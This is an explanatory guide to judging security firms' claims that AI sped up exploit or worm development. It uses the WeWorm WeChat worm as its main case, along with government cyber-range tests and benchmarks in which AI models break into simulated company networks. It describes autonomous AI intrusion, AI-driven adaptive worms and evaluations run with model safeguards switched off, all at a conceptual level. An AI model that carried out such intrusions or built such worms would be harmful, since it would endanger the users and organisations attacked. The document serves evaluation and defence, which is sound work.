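# How to assess a security vendor's claim that AI sped up building an exploit or worm

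## What a vendor demo can show and what a controlled evaluation adds

A security demonstration, or demo, publicly shows that an attack on a piece of software works. Security firms have published demos for decades, usually as a video with a short written account. In 2026 some firms also claim that AI cut the time needed to build the attack from months to days. A prominent example is *WeWorm* (2026), in which the security firm Calif announced a program that spreads from phone to phone through calls on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A video can be strong evidence that an attack works, but it can't show that AI made the work faster, because it doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI.

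### From flaw to worm

A **vulnerability** is a flaw that someone can use to make a program do something its owner does not allow. An **exploit** is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. For comparison, suppose the entry phone at a block of flats has a manufacturing fault, so that one odd sequence of tones releases the lock. The fault, like a vulnerability, may harm nobody for years. Somebody has to notice it, work out the tones and build a gadget that plays them reliably. The gadget corresponds to the exploit.

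**Remote code execution** (RCE) means running the attacker's commands on someone else's device over a network, as if the burglar could play the tones down a telephone line from another city. The attack is **zero-click** if it needs no action from the victim, just as the door might open without any resident picking up the handset. A **worm** is malicious software that spreads by itself from device to device, or account to account, as if the tones also made the entry phone ring every other building in its directory and play the same tones to each.

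Each stage is separate work, and a person or model that manages one may fail at the next. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures progress from vulnerability to exploit. Testers give a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and record how far it gets, from crashing the software to making it run any commands the attacker chooses. CAISI (2026), the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the benchmark jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on Kimi K3, a model from the developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on 20 flaws on average. Using AI to find a bug or crash a program is therefore a much smaller achievement than using it to write a working exploit. Building a worm takes still more work.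 Calif says its first remote code execution (RCE) exploit took about two days and the worm took another week.

### Worms built with AI and worms that run AI

Reports use "AI worm" for both AI-built and AI-driven worms, and mix the two up. WeWorm is an AI-built worm. People and AI worked on it before the demonstration, and Calif describes no model running inside the finished program. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes an AI-driven worm, which runs a language model on the computers it captures to work out an attack on each new target.

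It matters to defenders whether AI only helped build a worm or also directs it as it spreads. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted services in 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single vulnerability, and patching that vulnerability stopped it from spreading. A worm built with AI can be just as fixed in its methods once it is released. Guan and colleagues argue that no single patch would stop an AI-driven worm, because it can look for another way in.

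A claim that AI sped up building a worm is about the days or months before release. How fast the worm spreads afterwards, or how cleverly it adapts, doesn't show whether AI shortened that time, because even an AI-driven worm might have taken its human makers a year of ordinary engineering.

### What one success proves

In a vendor demo, a party with a commercial interest in the result designs, runs and reports the test, with no control group and no scoring rule fixed beforehand. The demo shows that the attack succeeded at least once, under some set of conditions. That is useful when a software maker has insisted that a certain kind of flaw could never lead to a takeover, because one genuine success disproves the claim.

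Beyond that, the viewer is mostly guessing. A video looks the same whether the attack worked on the first try or the two hundredth. It also looks the same however much of the work the AI did, since a model that writes a working exploit in only one session out of fifty still produces a working exploit. Selection among targets has the same effect on a larger scale. If a firm points an AI at twenty apps and breaks into one, its announcement can be entirely accurate, but a reader who hears only about the success may overestimate the success rate twentyfold.

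Outsiders also can't easily tell whether AI caused the success, since some professional security researchers would have built the exploit without it. The relevant measure is **uplift**, how much better people do with AI than similar people do without it. Measuring uplift properly requires comparing two groups, one with AI and one without, or the same people on comparable tasks with and without it. A claim about saved time needs at least a **human baseline**, a measured or estimated time and success rate for people doing the same task unaided. A vendor who says such jobs once took months is usually supplying that baseline from memory.

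Success against the call-handling code of one messaging app is also weak evidence that the AI would succeed against a bank's servers. It is not much better evidence for another messaging app, whose code may be older, newer or better written.

A controlled evaluation closes some of these gaps. The testers set the tasks, conditions and scoring in advance, run the test repeatedly, and report failures as well as successes.

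### "The Last Ones"

AISI, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced AI models, often before their release. Many of its cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Real intrusions take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses arranged so that gaining access at one point opens a way to the next.

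The best known of these is "The Last Ones". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines in 4 subnets (separate sections of the network), where the full attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to survey the network, steal login credentials, move from machine to machine and take unfamiliar programs apart to see how they work. The scoring groups the steps into 9 milestones, so evaluators can see where an incomplete run failed.

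The model starts with access to the network. Its **harness**, meaning the tools, instructions and control code around it, is fairly simple. The model reasons about its situation, issues a command, reads the output and repeats, using a standard set of security-testing tools and no human guidance. Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AISI put the cost of a run that long at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. AISI runs most of the leading models ten times because luck can affect the result of a single run.

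AISI reported the first complete solution in April 2026. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview finished all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

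If two models each had a slightly less than one-half chance of completing the range, their totals over ten runs would still differ by three or more about one time in four. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI also found that the newer checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. The model name in a vendor's announcement may likewise not identify exactly what the testers used.

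By the summer, models were completing the range fairly often. CAISI reported that the strongest models finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and that the most capable U.S. models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. If Moonshot AI had published only a video of that completed run, it would have looked much like a video of the strongest model, because the difference between them was in the other nine attempts.

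AISI tests every model on the same network, from the same starting point and under the same stated token limit, so it can attribute much of the difference in scores to the models. But it cannot always explain a failure. AISI notes that when a model stalls at a step, the record does not show whether the model lacked the technical skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

The most widely repeated figure from this work is AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. AISI did not get that figure by timing a group of experts on the range. It did time experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks, but cautions that even there, different experts might have been faster or slower. "The Last Ones" measures what a model can do alone, and does not compare a group of people working with AI to a group working without it. No score on this range can therefore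 confirm or refute the claim made by a firm like Calif, that skilled people with AI finished sooner than skilled people would have without it.

The range is also an easier target than a well-run company, so the test may well overstate the danger to a defended network. It has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The builders deliberately included a route to the database, and the model is given initial access. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems that an attacker has already entered. However, scores were still rising when the models ran out of tokens, so a better-funded attacker could probably get more out of the same model.

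### The harder range of December 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a later, more difficult range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research domains, and automated protection software on its machines. AISI built it with the U.S. security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

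Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had listed it in the summer among the models that nearly completed "The Last Ones". Chance will not explain the difference between 12 successes out of 12 and none, so these results are much firmer evidence of a difference between models than the spring results of 3 and 6 out of 10.

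Coverage of this result also shows that a single number can mislead even when it comes from a careful evaluation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The five-hour figure is presumably the fastest run. A reader who saw only that figure would think the model was about three times faster than it typically was, and vendor demos often provide no median to correct that impression.

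AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though still no login credentials. AISI published the error, and Mathur reports that the next version will test starting positions both outside and inside the network. A vendor's test setup can contain a similar error, and viewers of the video would be unlikely to spot it.

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reported. The two statements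 are compatible because AISI was talking about what the models can do, and Haigh about what would happen to an organisation that actively defends itself.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, argues that useful assessments will probably need live defenders from now on, because AI agents have outgrown simpler settings. It adds that such tests cost far more to build and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. For claims that AI sped up development, the most important gap is that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes.

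### Why vendor demos still count for something

Vendors profit from their demos, as critics often point out. A striking attack brings press coverage, which brings customers. Calif ends its announcement by saying that it uses its research to help its customers defend themselves, and it invites readers to get in touch. A lab that sells the AI model also benefits when the model looks capable.

A vendor's demo is more likely to be selective than fake, because a firm whose customers are security professionals has a lot to lose from faking one. The firm chooses which projects to announce, which run to film and which past effort to compare it with, and it has little reason to publicize a month in which the AI produced nothing useful. It makes sense to be only slightly skeptical of claims an outsider can test, such as whether the flaw existed and whether the exploit ran, and much more skeptical of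 the vendor's account of how many attempts failed, how much of the work the AI did and how long the job would have taken otherwise, since only the vendor knows these things.

Vendor demos still have one real advantage, which is that vendors attack software people are using now. Calif had no guarantee that WeChat contained a flaw it could find, whereas "The Last Ones" was built with a way through, and ExploitBench starts from flaws already found. A large part of a real attack is finding out whether there is an opening at all, and a test that supplies the opening cannot measure that. Zero Energy came closer because it had no planted route, but it was still a simulation with no real users.

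An evaluation can combine real targets with preset scoring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the commercial evaluator Irregular, reports scored tests on real software and hardware without planted vulnerabilities or predefined routes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough, but the report includes the failures, so readers can count them.

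Tests of this quality take time to prepare. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the range was beaten [the first time anyone used it](#). A vendor with a phone, a popular app and a model can publish a demo much sooner, and for a while that demo may be the only public evidence that a new kind of attack is feasible.

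## Splitting the announcement into separate claims

News stories about WeWorm disagree on what the worm attacks, how long it took to build and whether it harmed anyone. Before judging a claim like this, a reader needs the account written by the people who did the work. For WeWorm, that is the article Calif published on its website on 8 September 2026. Calif also posted a shorter notice on its blog that day, and its chief executive, Thai Duong, spoke to The New York Times.

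Most other accounts are based on these. For example, SC Media's *New WeWorm tool hacks Android and iOS phones via WeChat calls* cites Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WeChat Zero-Click Worm Hijacking Phones via Calls*, which cites Calif's article. When several outlets agree, they may therefore all be repeating one source.

### The announcement

In its demonstration, Calif used a Google Pixel 10a running Android to call an iPhone 17e and took over the iPhone's WeChat while the phone was still ringing. The researchers then used the compromised iPhone to call another Pixel 10a and take over its WeChat in the same way. They also released separate videos of the exploit working on Android and on iOS.

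By Calif's account, the exploit takes seconds and gives the attacker full control of the victim's WeChat account, including reading and sending messages and making calls. It works even if the victim doesn't answer the call, and a victim who does answer hears nothing. Declining the call stops that attempt, but the attacker can call again later, perhaps while the victim is asleep. To control the whole phone, an attacker would also need flaws in Android or iOS. Calif says it has found and reported such flaws, but The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* notes that Calif has not published the combined attack.

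The attacker also has to be on the victim's friend list. Calif calls this "not much of a barrier", because an attacker can take over a friend's account first. That is a good answer once the worm is spreading, since every captured account has its own friends. It is less convincing for the first victim, because a stranger could not call just any of WeChat's 1.4 billion monthly users. He would first have to get onto somebody's friend list or break into a friend's account some other way.

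Calif describes the flaw only as memory corruption in the part of WeChat that handles internet calls. Memory corruption is an error that lets a program damage data in its own memory. Calif is withholding the technical details until a conference talk, while it studies similar weaknesses in other messaging apps.

### Five claims about the worm and AI

The few sentences about AI contain separate claims, and some can be true while others are false. The worm could work perfectly even if people built nearly all of it. AI could also have done nearly all the work and still taken longer than a good team would have taken alone.

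| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What Calif published |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works | A successful test by an outsider, or confirmation from Tencent, which owns WeChat | Videos, phone models and the general type of flaw |
| AI did "most of the work" | Complete session logs that separate what people did from what the models did | A sentence on what people contributed; no logs or model names |
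| It took about two days plus a week | Dated records of when work started and stopped, with hours worked | Two round figures and a dated timeline |
| It once took "a larger team months" | Records of similar past projects, or a team doing the same job without AI | No example, team size or source |
| "Less skilled actors" can now do it | A test of less skilled people with and without AI | No test |

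The claim that the attack works is better supported than the others because Tencent has confirmed the flaw, but it contains several smaller claims. A worm spreads by itself, and "we then used the compromised iPhone" doesn't make clear whether the program or a researcher placed the second call. Calif's warning that attackers could compromise "over a billion phones (or accounts)" is a projection from a test on three phones. It assumes, among other things, that Tencent would not notice and block the calls.

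"Most of the work" could mean most of the hours, steps or lines of code, and AI's share can be very different for each. For example, a model might write 95% of the code while people make the few decisions without which the code would be useless. Calif says its team "provided the judgment about what to target and how to test it safely", but The Next Web reports that Duong told the Times his team had to "babysit the entire process" to get a working worm. Both descriptions could be accurate, but someone who read only the first would probably imagine much less human effort.

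The time claim needs a start, an end and a description of the work in between. Calif does not say whether its figures of two days and one week are elapsed time or working time, and its dated timeline runs longer.

Calif says such a worm used to take months and a *larger* team, so it is comparing both time and people, but it doesn't give the size of either team. Suppose the work once took ten people three months, or roughly 600 days of labour in total. The announcement would fit two people at Calif working for nine days, which would cut the labour by a factor of about 33, but it would also fit eight people, which would cut it by a factor of about 8.

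The claim about less skilled attackers is the most alarming, and it does not follow from the other four. Kantra (2026), writing for the technology site Techlicious, notes that Duong is known for his earlier work on Google's security team. A demonstration by people like him shows what experts can do with AI. Calif's claim has some support, because a newcomer has less to learn if AI does most of the work, but the remaining part may be what takes years to learn. Choosing a promising target is a plausible example.

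Calif also warns that someone could release a worm like this after getting hold of "a half-finished version", and compares this to how WannaCry spread. That danger is real, but leaks are not evidence that AI has made unskilled people more capable, because someone who steals a nearly finished worm doesn't need AI to build it.

The article ends with opinions about policy, including the view that AI gives "the good guys the upper hand". Readers can judge that view separately from the claims about WeWorm, since the demo does not compare attackers with defenders.

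### How the claims changed in retelling

The most serious change concerns harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents, and it labels the text of its WeWorm entry as AI-generated. The entry, *AI-Developed Worm Exploits WeChat Vulnerability, Threatens Over a Billion Accounts*, classes WeWorm as an incident because the worm "directly led to unauthorized account breaches" and caused "realized harm". But the only takeovers on record were on Calif's own test phones. Although the OECD attaches a notice that the monitor's information does not represent its official views, a researcher who counted incidents from the database would still count a demonstration as an attack.

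Tencent told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, that it had "no evidence that the issue was exploited or that any user was affected". Paganini (2026), in *WeChat Worm Can Hijack Accounts Without Victims Answering Calls*, credits that finding to the researchers instead. The difference matters because Tencent runs WeChat's servers and is much better placed than Calif to look for signs of an attack, but also has an obvious interest in reassuring its users. "No evidence" is also weaker than proof that nothing happened, especially since Tencent has not described how it checked.

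Other retellings made the attack seem broader or harder to stop. Infosecurity Magazine described a tool capable of "hacking Android and iOS phones", but Calif had demonstrated control of WeChat accounts. SC Media wrote that "even declining the call does not prevent the exploit", though Calif says declining stops that attempt. Semafor's *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool* (2026) left out the friend-list condition.

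Willison's (2026) blog post consists of an excerpt from Calif's article. The excerpt is accurate and marks its cuts, but the cuts removed the friend-list condition, and the excerpt stops before the dated timeline. It keeps the ringing phone, the two days, the week and the months. An accurate quotation can therefore leave readers with a stronger claim than the original author made.

Summaries of the Times story also gave AI a larger part in the work. The headline of Prime's Russian summary, *ИИ создал червя, способного взломать сотни миллионов аккаунтов WeChat* (2026), translates as "AI created a worm able to hack hundreds of millions of WeChat accounts" and mentions no people. i24NEWS's Arabic summary, *في غضون ساعات فقط.. الصين تواجه تهديدًا خطيرًا وقاتلًا*, calls WeWorm an attack tool that relies on AI, which makes a worm built with AI sound like one that runs AI as it spreads.

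Most retellings kept the figure of two days but changed what work it covers. Calif used it for finding the bug and writing the first exploit. ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) and the AFP story in The Standard used it for finding the bug alone. In eSecurity Planet's *AI-Assisted WeChat Worm Put 1 Billion Accounts at Potential Risk*, the AI found the bug in July and engineers then wrote the exploit in two days, so the figure there measures the engineers' speed rather than the AI's.

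Calif's own blog notice contributed to the confusion. It describes an attack that spreads to the victim's friends but gives only the two-day figure, omitting the extra week for the worm. Someone who read only that notice could reasonably conclude that the whole worm took two days.

The shortest figure came from World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. The headline and AI-generated summary of its article *美機構揭「微信蠕蟲」 數小時可入侵、破壞力如核武* give a few hours as the time needed to break into WeChat, but the article itself reports that development took more than a week. The figure probably comes from Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the U.S. National Security Agency, who reviewed the research before publication. The Next Web quotes him as telling the Times, "Within hours, you could reach hundreds of millions of devices." He was estimating how fast the worm would spread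 after its release. Of the durations reported for WeWorm, only the days or weeks it took to build are relevant to whether AI sped up development, since the seconds refer to taking over an account and the hours to spreading widely.

Meanwhile, the human baseline got longer. Calif wrote that a larger team once needed months, while Prime, attributing the comparison to Duong, says such tools used to require many years of manual work. Duong may have given the Times a different comparison from the one in his company's article. If so, that is another reason to ask where the baseline comes from, because changing it from months to years multiplies the claimed speed-up several times without new evidence.

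Reports also conflict on which models Calif used. According to The Next Web, Calif told the Times that it had used a mix of open-source and leading U.S. models but declined to name them. eSecurity Planet also reports that the researchers did not identify the models. But Prime, citing the Times as well, says they included Anthropic's Mythos. Both accounts could be true, since Calif says the Times spent time following its work, and a reporter might have learned of one model even if Calif declined to list them. Calif's own article names none, so it is safest to treat the use of Mythos as unconfirmed.

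Whether the decisive steps came from a commercial or an open-source model would affect how much to worry about less skilled attackers. A commercial model's developer could at least try to detect and block such use, but no company could prevent a repeat by cutting off a customer's access to an open-source model, which people can download and run themselves.

Most of these changes look like ordinary shortening by writers on a deadline. A reader can usually catch them by comparing the news sentence with the original on who did the work, what they did it to, under what conditions and how long it took.

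### When the original claim is the problem

Going back to the first-hand statement does not help if that statement goes beyond its evidence. For example, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, says that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" and has a similar statement in its subtitle. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

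The underlying figure is the share of attacks by criminal groups that Siegel and colleagues described as using AI. They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%, to these groups, counting every recorded attack by each one. A gang that had used a chatbot once to polish an email would have all its attacks in the total, including those in which AI played no part.

Another problem is that the 80% appears to be eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten gangs, with every other ransomware group left out. In the paper's tables, 2,272 is the exact total of attacks for eight gangs. The 2,811 is the exact total of 2024 attacks by ten gangs in a later table, which Siegel and colleagues present as the top ten "AI-associated" ransomware groups. The 80% also depends heavily on a few decisions about which gangs use AI. Moving LockBit alone out of the AI column would reduce the share to 52%.

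Those decisions rested on weak evidence. For Akira, a gang responsible for 314 of the counted attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page whose title warns that the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but a prediction about 2025 cannot show that AI drove attacks in 2024. They also present WannaCry, the 2017 worm, as an example of a self-spreading, AI-powered attack. Socket's *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* points out that Siegel and colleagues provided neither a dataset nor a definition of "AI-enabled".

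The claim still spread, in a stronger form. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said in September that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". It omitted the original paper's more careful wording about groups that use AI.

Security researchers then publicly criticized the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the claims about the gangs were untrue. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him adding that companies that respond to break-ins still mostly see old methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. This is good evidence against a wave of AI-driven break-ins, but weaker evidence about whether gangs use AI for other tasks, such as writing emails, which would leave little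 trace in records of how they got in.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and replaced it with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", TechRadar reports. Two of the four authors worked at Safe Security, which, according to Socket, sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk. The paper told executives that an "AI-enabled security roadmap" would be crucial, so the company stood to gain if readers believed the figure. That was a good reason to examine the method closely, even with MIT's name on the cover, but only the method could show whether the figure was wrong.

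According to TechRadar, which credits The Register, Siegel responded to the criticism by listing the paper's main points: the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can prepare now. These claims are much more modest, and the first may well be true. But if researchers still need a way to measure AI's use in ransomware, they can't yet know that it drives 80% of attacks.

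## Checking that the attack works

It makes sense to check that the attack works before assessing whether AI helped to build it. If the exploit fails outside the vendor's own lab, the vendor hasn't finished the job it says AI sped up.

### Ranking the evidence

From strongest to weakest, the usual evidence that an attack works is:

1. An unconnected party reproduces the attack.
2. The software's maker confirms it.
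3. The maker releases a fix or an advisory (a public notice about a flaw) that matches the claim.
4. A named expert reviews the work.
5. A witness watches the attack.
6. The firm releases a video.

The order depends on whether the person vouching for the attack would have noticed a fake, and whether they would have wanted to find one.

Reproduction comes first because people who repeat an attack on their own equipment don't have to take the firm's word that it works. Sometimes real attacks by criminals or spies provide the proof. In October 2026, details leaked of PHP2Shell, a set of flaws that Calif had found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that the security company Dream then found traces of a campaign that had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 25 firewalls, the devices that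 filter a network's traffic. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, updated its advisory to say that attackers were exploiting the flaws in its products. By then, a video from Calif was no longer needed to show that the flaws could be exploited.

Outsiders can also check part of a claim. In November, Calif announced Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java software that runs many business servers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Java's maintainers released fixes the same afternoon, and another security firm, Upwind, worked out which servers were exposed. The flaw affected only servers with certain recent processors, and only after they had used the faulty function about 10,000 times, so an idle server might be safe. The fixes and Upwind's analysis are good evidence for the flaw but weaker evidence for the full takeover, because Calif is withholding its exploits for specific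 applications.

Confirmation from the product's maker is the second-best evidence. The maker has the source code and can test the attack on its own systems, and it would usually prefer to say the report was wrong. However, makers often confirm less than the security firm claimed. For example, a maker may confirm that there was a flaw but not that a stranger could run commands on your phone, so it's worth checking the maker's exact words.

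A fix is weaker evidence than a confirmation because makers also repair flaws that nobody has managed to exploit. It is stronger evidence if it matches the firm's claim on the part of the software affected, the versions and the effect. Many fixed flaws have a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE identifier, which is a number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Neither proves that anyone has built a working attack. For example, Help Net Security's *Signal flaw could expose audio and video even after users hang up* (2026) describes a flaw that has a CVE identifier and a score of 9.3, in the calling software of the messaging app Signal. The flaw's discoverer labelled the demonstration "conceptual". The flaw is probably real, since Signal's calling library has a fix for it, but the score measures how bad an attack would be, so somebody still has to show that the attack works.

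The last three kinds of evidence depend on what the firm chooses to show. An expert can ask difficult questions and has a reputation to protect, but may see only a written account. A witness can rule out video editing, but probably can't tell whether the researchers altered the phone beforehand. Someone who sees only a video can't rule out either kind of tampering.

### The evidence for WeWorm

On this ranking, the evidence for WeWorm is fairly good, but none of it is of the best kind. In September The Next Web described the public evidence as "a three-phone demo and a timeline", and said it had not tested the exploit itself. Outsiders will now find the exploit hard to test. With most desktop software, a researcher can install an old version and try the attack, but Tencent blocked WeWorm on its own servers, so the attack should fail even against an old copy of WeChat.

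Tencent's confirmation is the strongest evidence available. A Tencent spokeswoman confirmed the vulnerability to The New York Times, according to The Next Web. Calif says it sent Tencent its technical analysis and working exploits on 3 September. It says Tencent confirmed the next day that an attacker could use the flaw to execute commands remotely, which is essentially what Calif had claimed.

Only Calif has publicly reported that second, stronger confirmation. Tencent's statement to AFP, carried by The Standard, referred to a "potential security issue", which could describe almost any bug. Calif probably didn't invent the stronger version, because Tencent was answering reporters' questions that same week and could easily have denied it.

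Tencent's confirmation doesn't cover everything in the video. Calif doesn't say whether Tencent's engineers tested the spread from phone to phone, so the only evidence for that is Calif's own demonstration. The spread is plausible, since someone who controls a WeChat account can presumably use it to place calls. Calif also claims that an attacker could go on to control the whole phone, but the only support for this is Calif's own statement.

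Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency scientist who reviewed the research, told the Times it was one of the most troubling attacks he had seen. His judgment is some evidence that the attack works, but The Next Web doesn't report whether he ran the exploit, watched it or read about it. If he only read about it, he could have spotted a technically absurd claim but not that the phone was rigged.

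The Times may have witnessed the attack. Calif's blog notice says the newspaper "spent time following our work", which could mean that a reporter watched the phones being taken over or interviewed the people who did it. Calif also briefed White House officials, and one of them acknowledged the briefing to the Times, but this confirms only that a meeting took place.

The fix is harder to interpret, because a company can block an exploit without repairing the flaw it uses. Calif says that the app versions Tencent released on 21 August "mitigated the bug", and that by 28 August a change on Tencent's servers had stopped the exploit for all users. The owner of the faulty entry phone could replace the unit, or the telephone company could refuse to carry that one sequence of tones. Refusing the tones would defeat the known gadget, but another sequence might still open the door.

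Tencent told AFP that it had "implemented a fix" on its servers and that users did not need to update the app. Calif says only that Tencent has mitigated "our exploit". When The Hacker News, a security news site, asked whether Tencent had repaired the underlying flaw, Calif said it could not comment. It is also unclear from the dates whether the flaw was repaired. Tencent told Calif on 26 August that it was assessing the issue, five days after releasing the versions that supposedly dealt with it. One team may not have known about another's work, or the update may have helped by accident.

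The answer matters a great deal to WeChat's users, but it is much less important for judging whether the attack worked. If the exploit worked until the servers changed and then stopped, it must have been doing something, although Calif is also the source for that difference.

WeWorm's flaw also has no advisory, and The Hacker News could find no CVE identifier for it. Tencent's release notes mentioned only bug fixes. By contrast, Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to product makers, has a public entry for a much milder WeChat flaw from 2019, which could redirect users to an outside page. The entry gives a CVE identifier, a severity score of 4.3 and the number of the fixed version.

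The latest notice on Tencent's security response site dates from April 2022, so Tencent's silence about this flaw looks like its normal practice. The silence is not evidence that WeWorm is fake, but it leaves readers without a description of the flaw, or a list of affected versions, from a source other than Calif.

Calif's record makes a hoax even less likely, because other companies' fixes and advisories confirmed both PHP2Shell and Java4Shell within weeks. Overall, it is very likely that Calif could run commands on a phone by calling it through WeChat, and likely that the worm spread between the three phones as Calif described.

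### Conditions to ask about

A genuine attack may still work only in circumstances that few victims share. Useful questions include:

- Which versions of the app and the operating system did the researchers attack, and were those versions current?
- Did anyone switch off a protection that ordinary users have?
- What access did the attacker need beforehand?
- Who owned the test accounts and devices, and had anyone prepared them?
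- How many devices did the researchers try, and of how many models?

Calif has answered some of these questions. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức's *Thông qua cuộc gọi WeChat có thể chiếm quyền smartphone*, drawing on The Hacker News, reports that Calif attacked WeChat 8.0.76 on Android and 8.0.75 on iOS. Those were the last versions before the August updates, so Calif did not attack an outdated app. The version numbers are easy to confuse, because Calif attacked 8.0.76 on Android, but on iOS 8.0.76 is the version with the mitigation.

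Calif also tested on iOS 26.6 and some older versions of Android. Older systems can lack newer protections, so it would help to know which Android versions it used. Calif's article doesn't say whether the phones had all their normal protections switched on. The company hasn't said whether it tried WeChat on HarmonyOS (Huawei's operating system), Windows, Mac or Linux. Neither company has published a full list of affected versions.

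The attack requires prior access in the form of a WeChat friendship, and Calif controlled both accounts in the demo. WeChat banned Calif's accounts from 25 to 28 July, starting the day after Calif reported the bug, and Calif doesn't say why. If WeChat's automatic defences had detected the researchers' early experiments, a real worm might have faced the same defences, but if an employee had reacted to the report, the ban would not be evidence of how an outbreak would go.

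Test conditions can also change what a success rate means. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with five attempts at each. The model produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%), while the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two.

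But the 72.4% is a poor guide to how often the model could break into somebody's computer through Firefox. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, along with other protections. An attacker facing the real browser would usually need a second exploit to get out of the sandbox. Every attempt also began from a crash that someone had already found. The comparison between the two models is still informative, since both had the same help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that examined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

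Exploit code can run without errors and print a success message only because the person or model that wrote it also wrote the target and put the vulnerability there. Such a test doesn't show that the exploit works against real software. An outsider who runs the same code against an ordinary copy of the software will discover this in minutes, which is another reason reproduction is stronger evidence than any number of videos.

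### How counts shrink on inspection

Some announcements claim thousands of flaws instead of one attack. In April 2026, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware reports that the figure was an extrapolation. Expert contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in about 90% of them.

A sample of 198 reports is large enough. If Anthropic had drawn it at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie within about four percentage points of 90%, however many thousand reports there were. But a hand-picked sample, such as the reports that looked most convincing, would reveal little about the rest. The reviewers were also Anthropic's contractors. Even a perfect sample could not show how many of the flaws an attacker could use, because an expert can agree that a flaw looks severe without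 anyone building an exploit for it.

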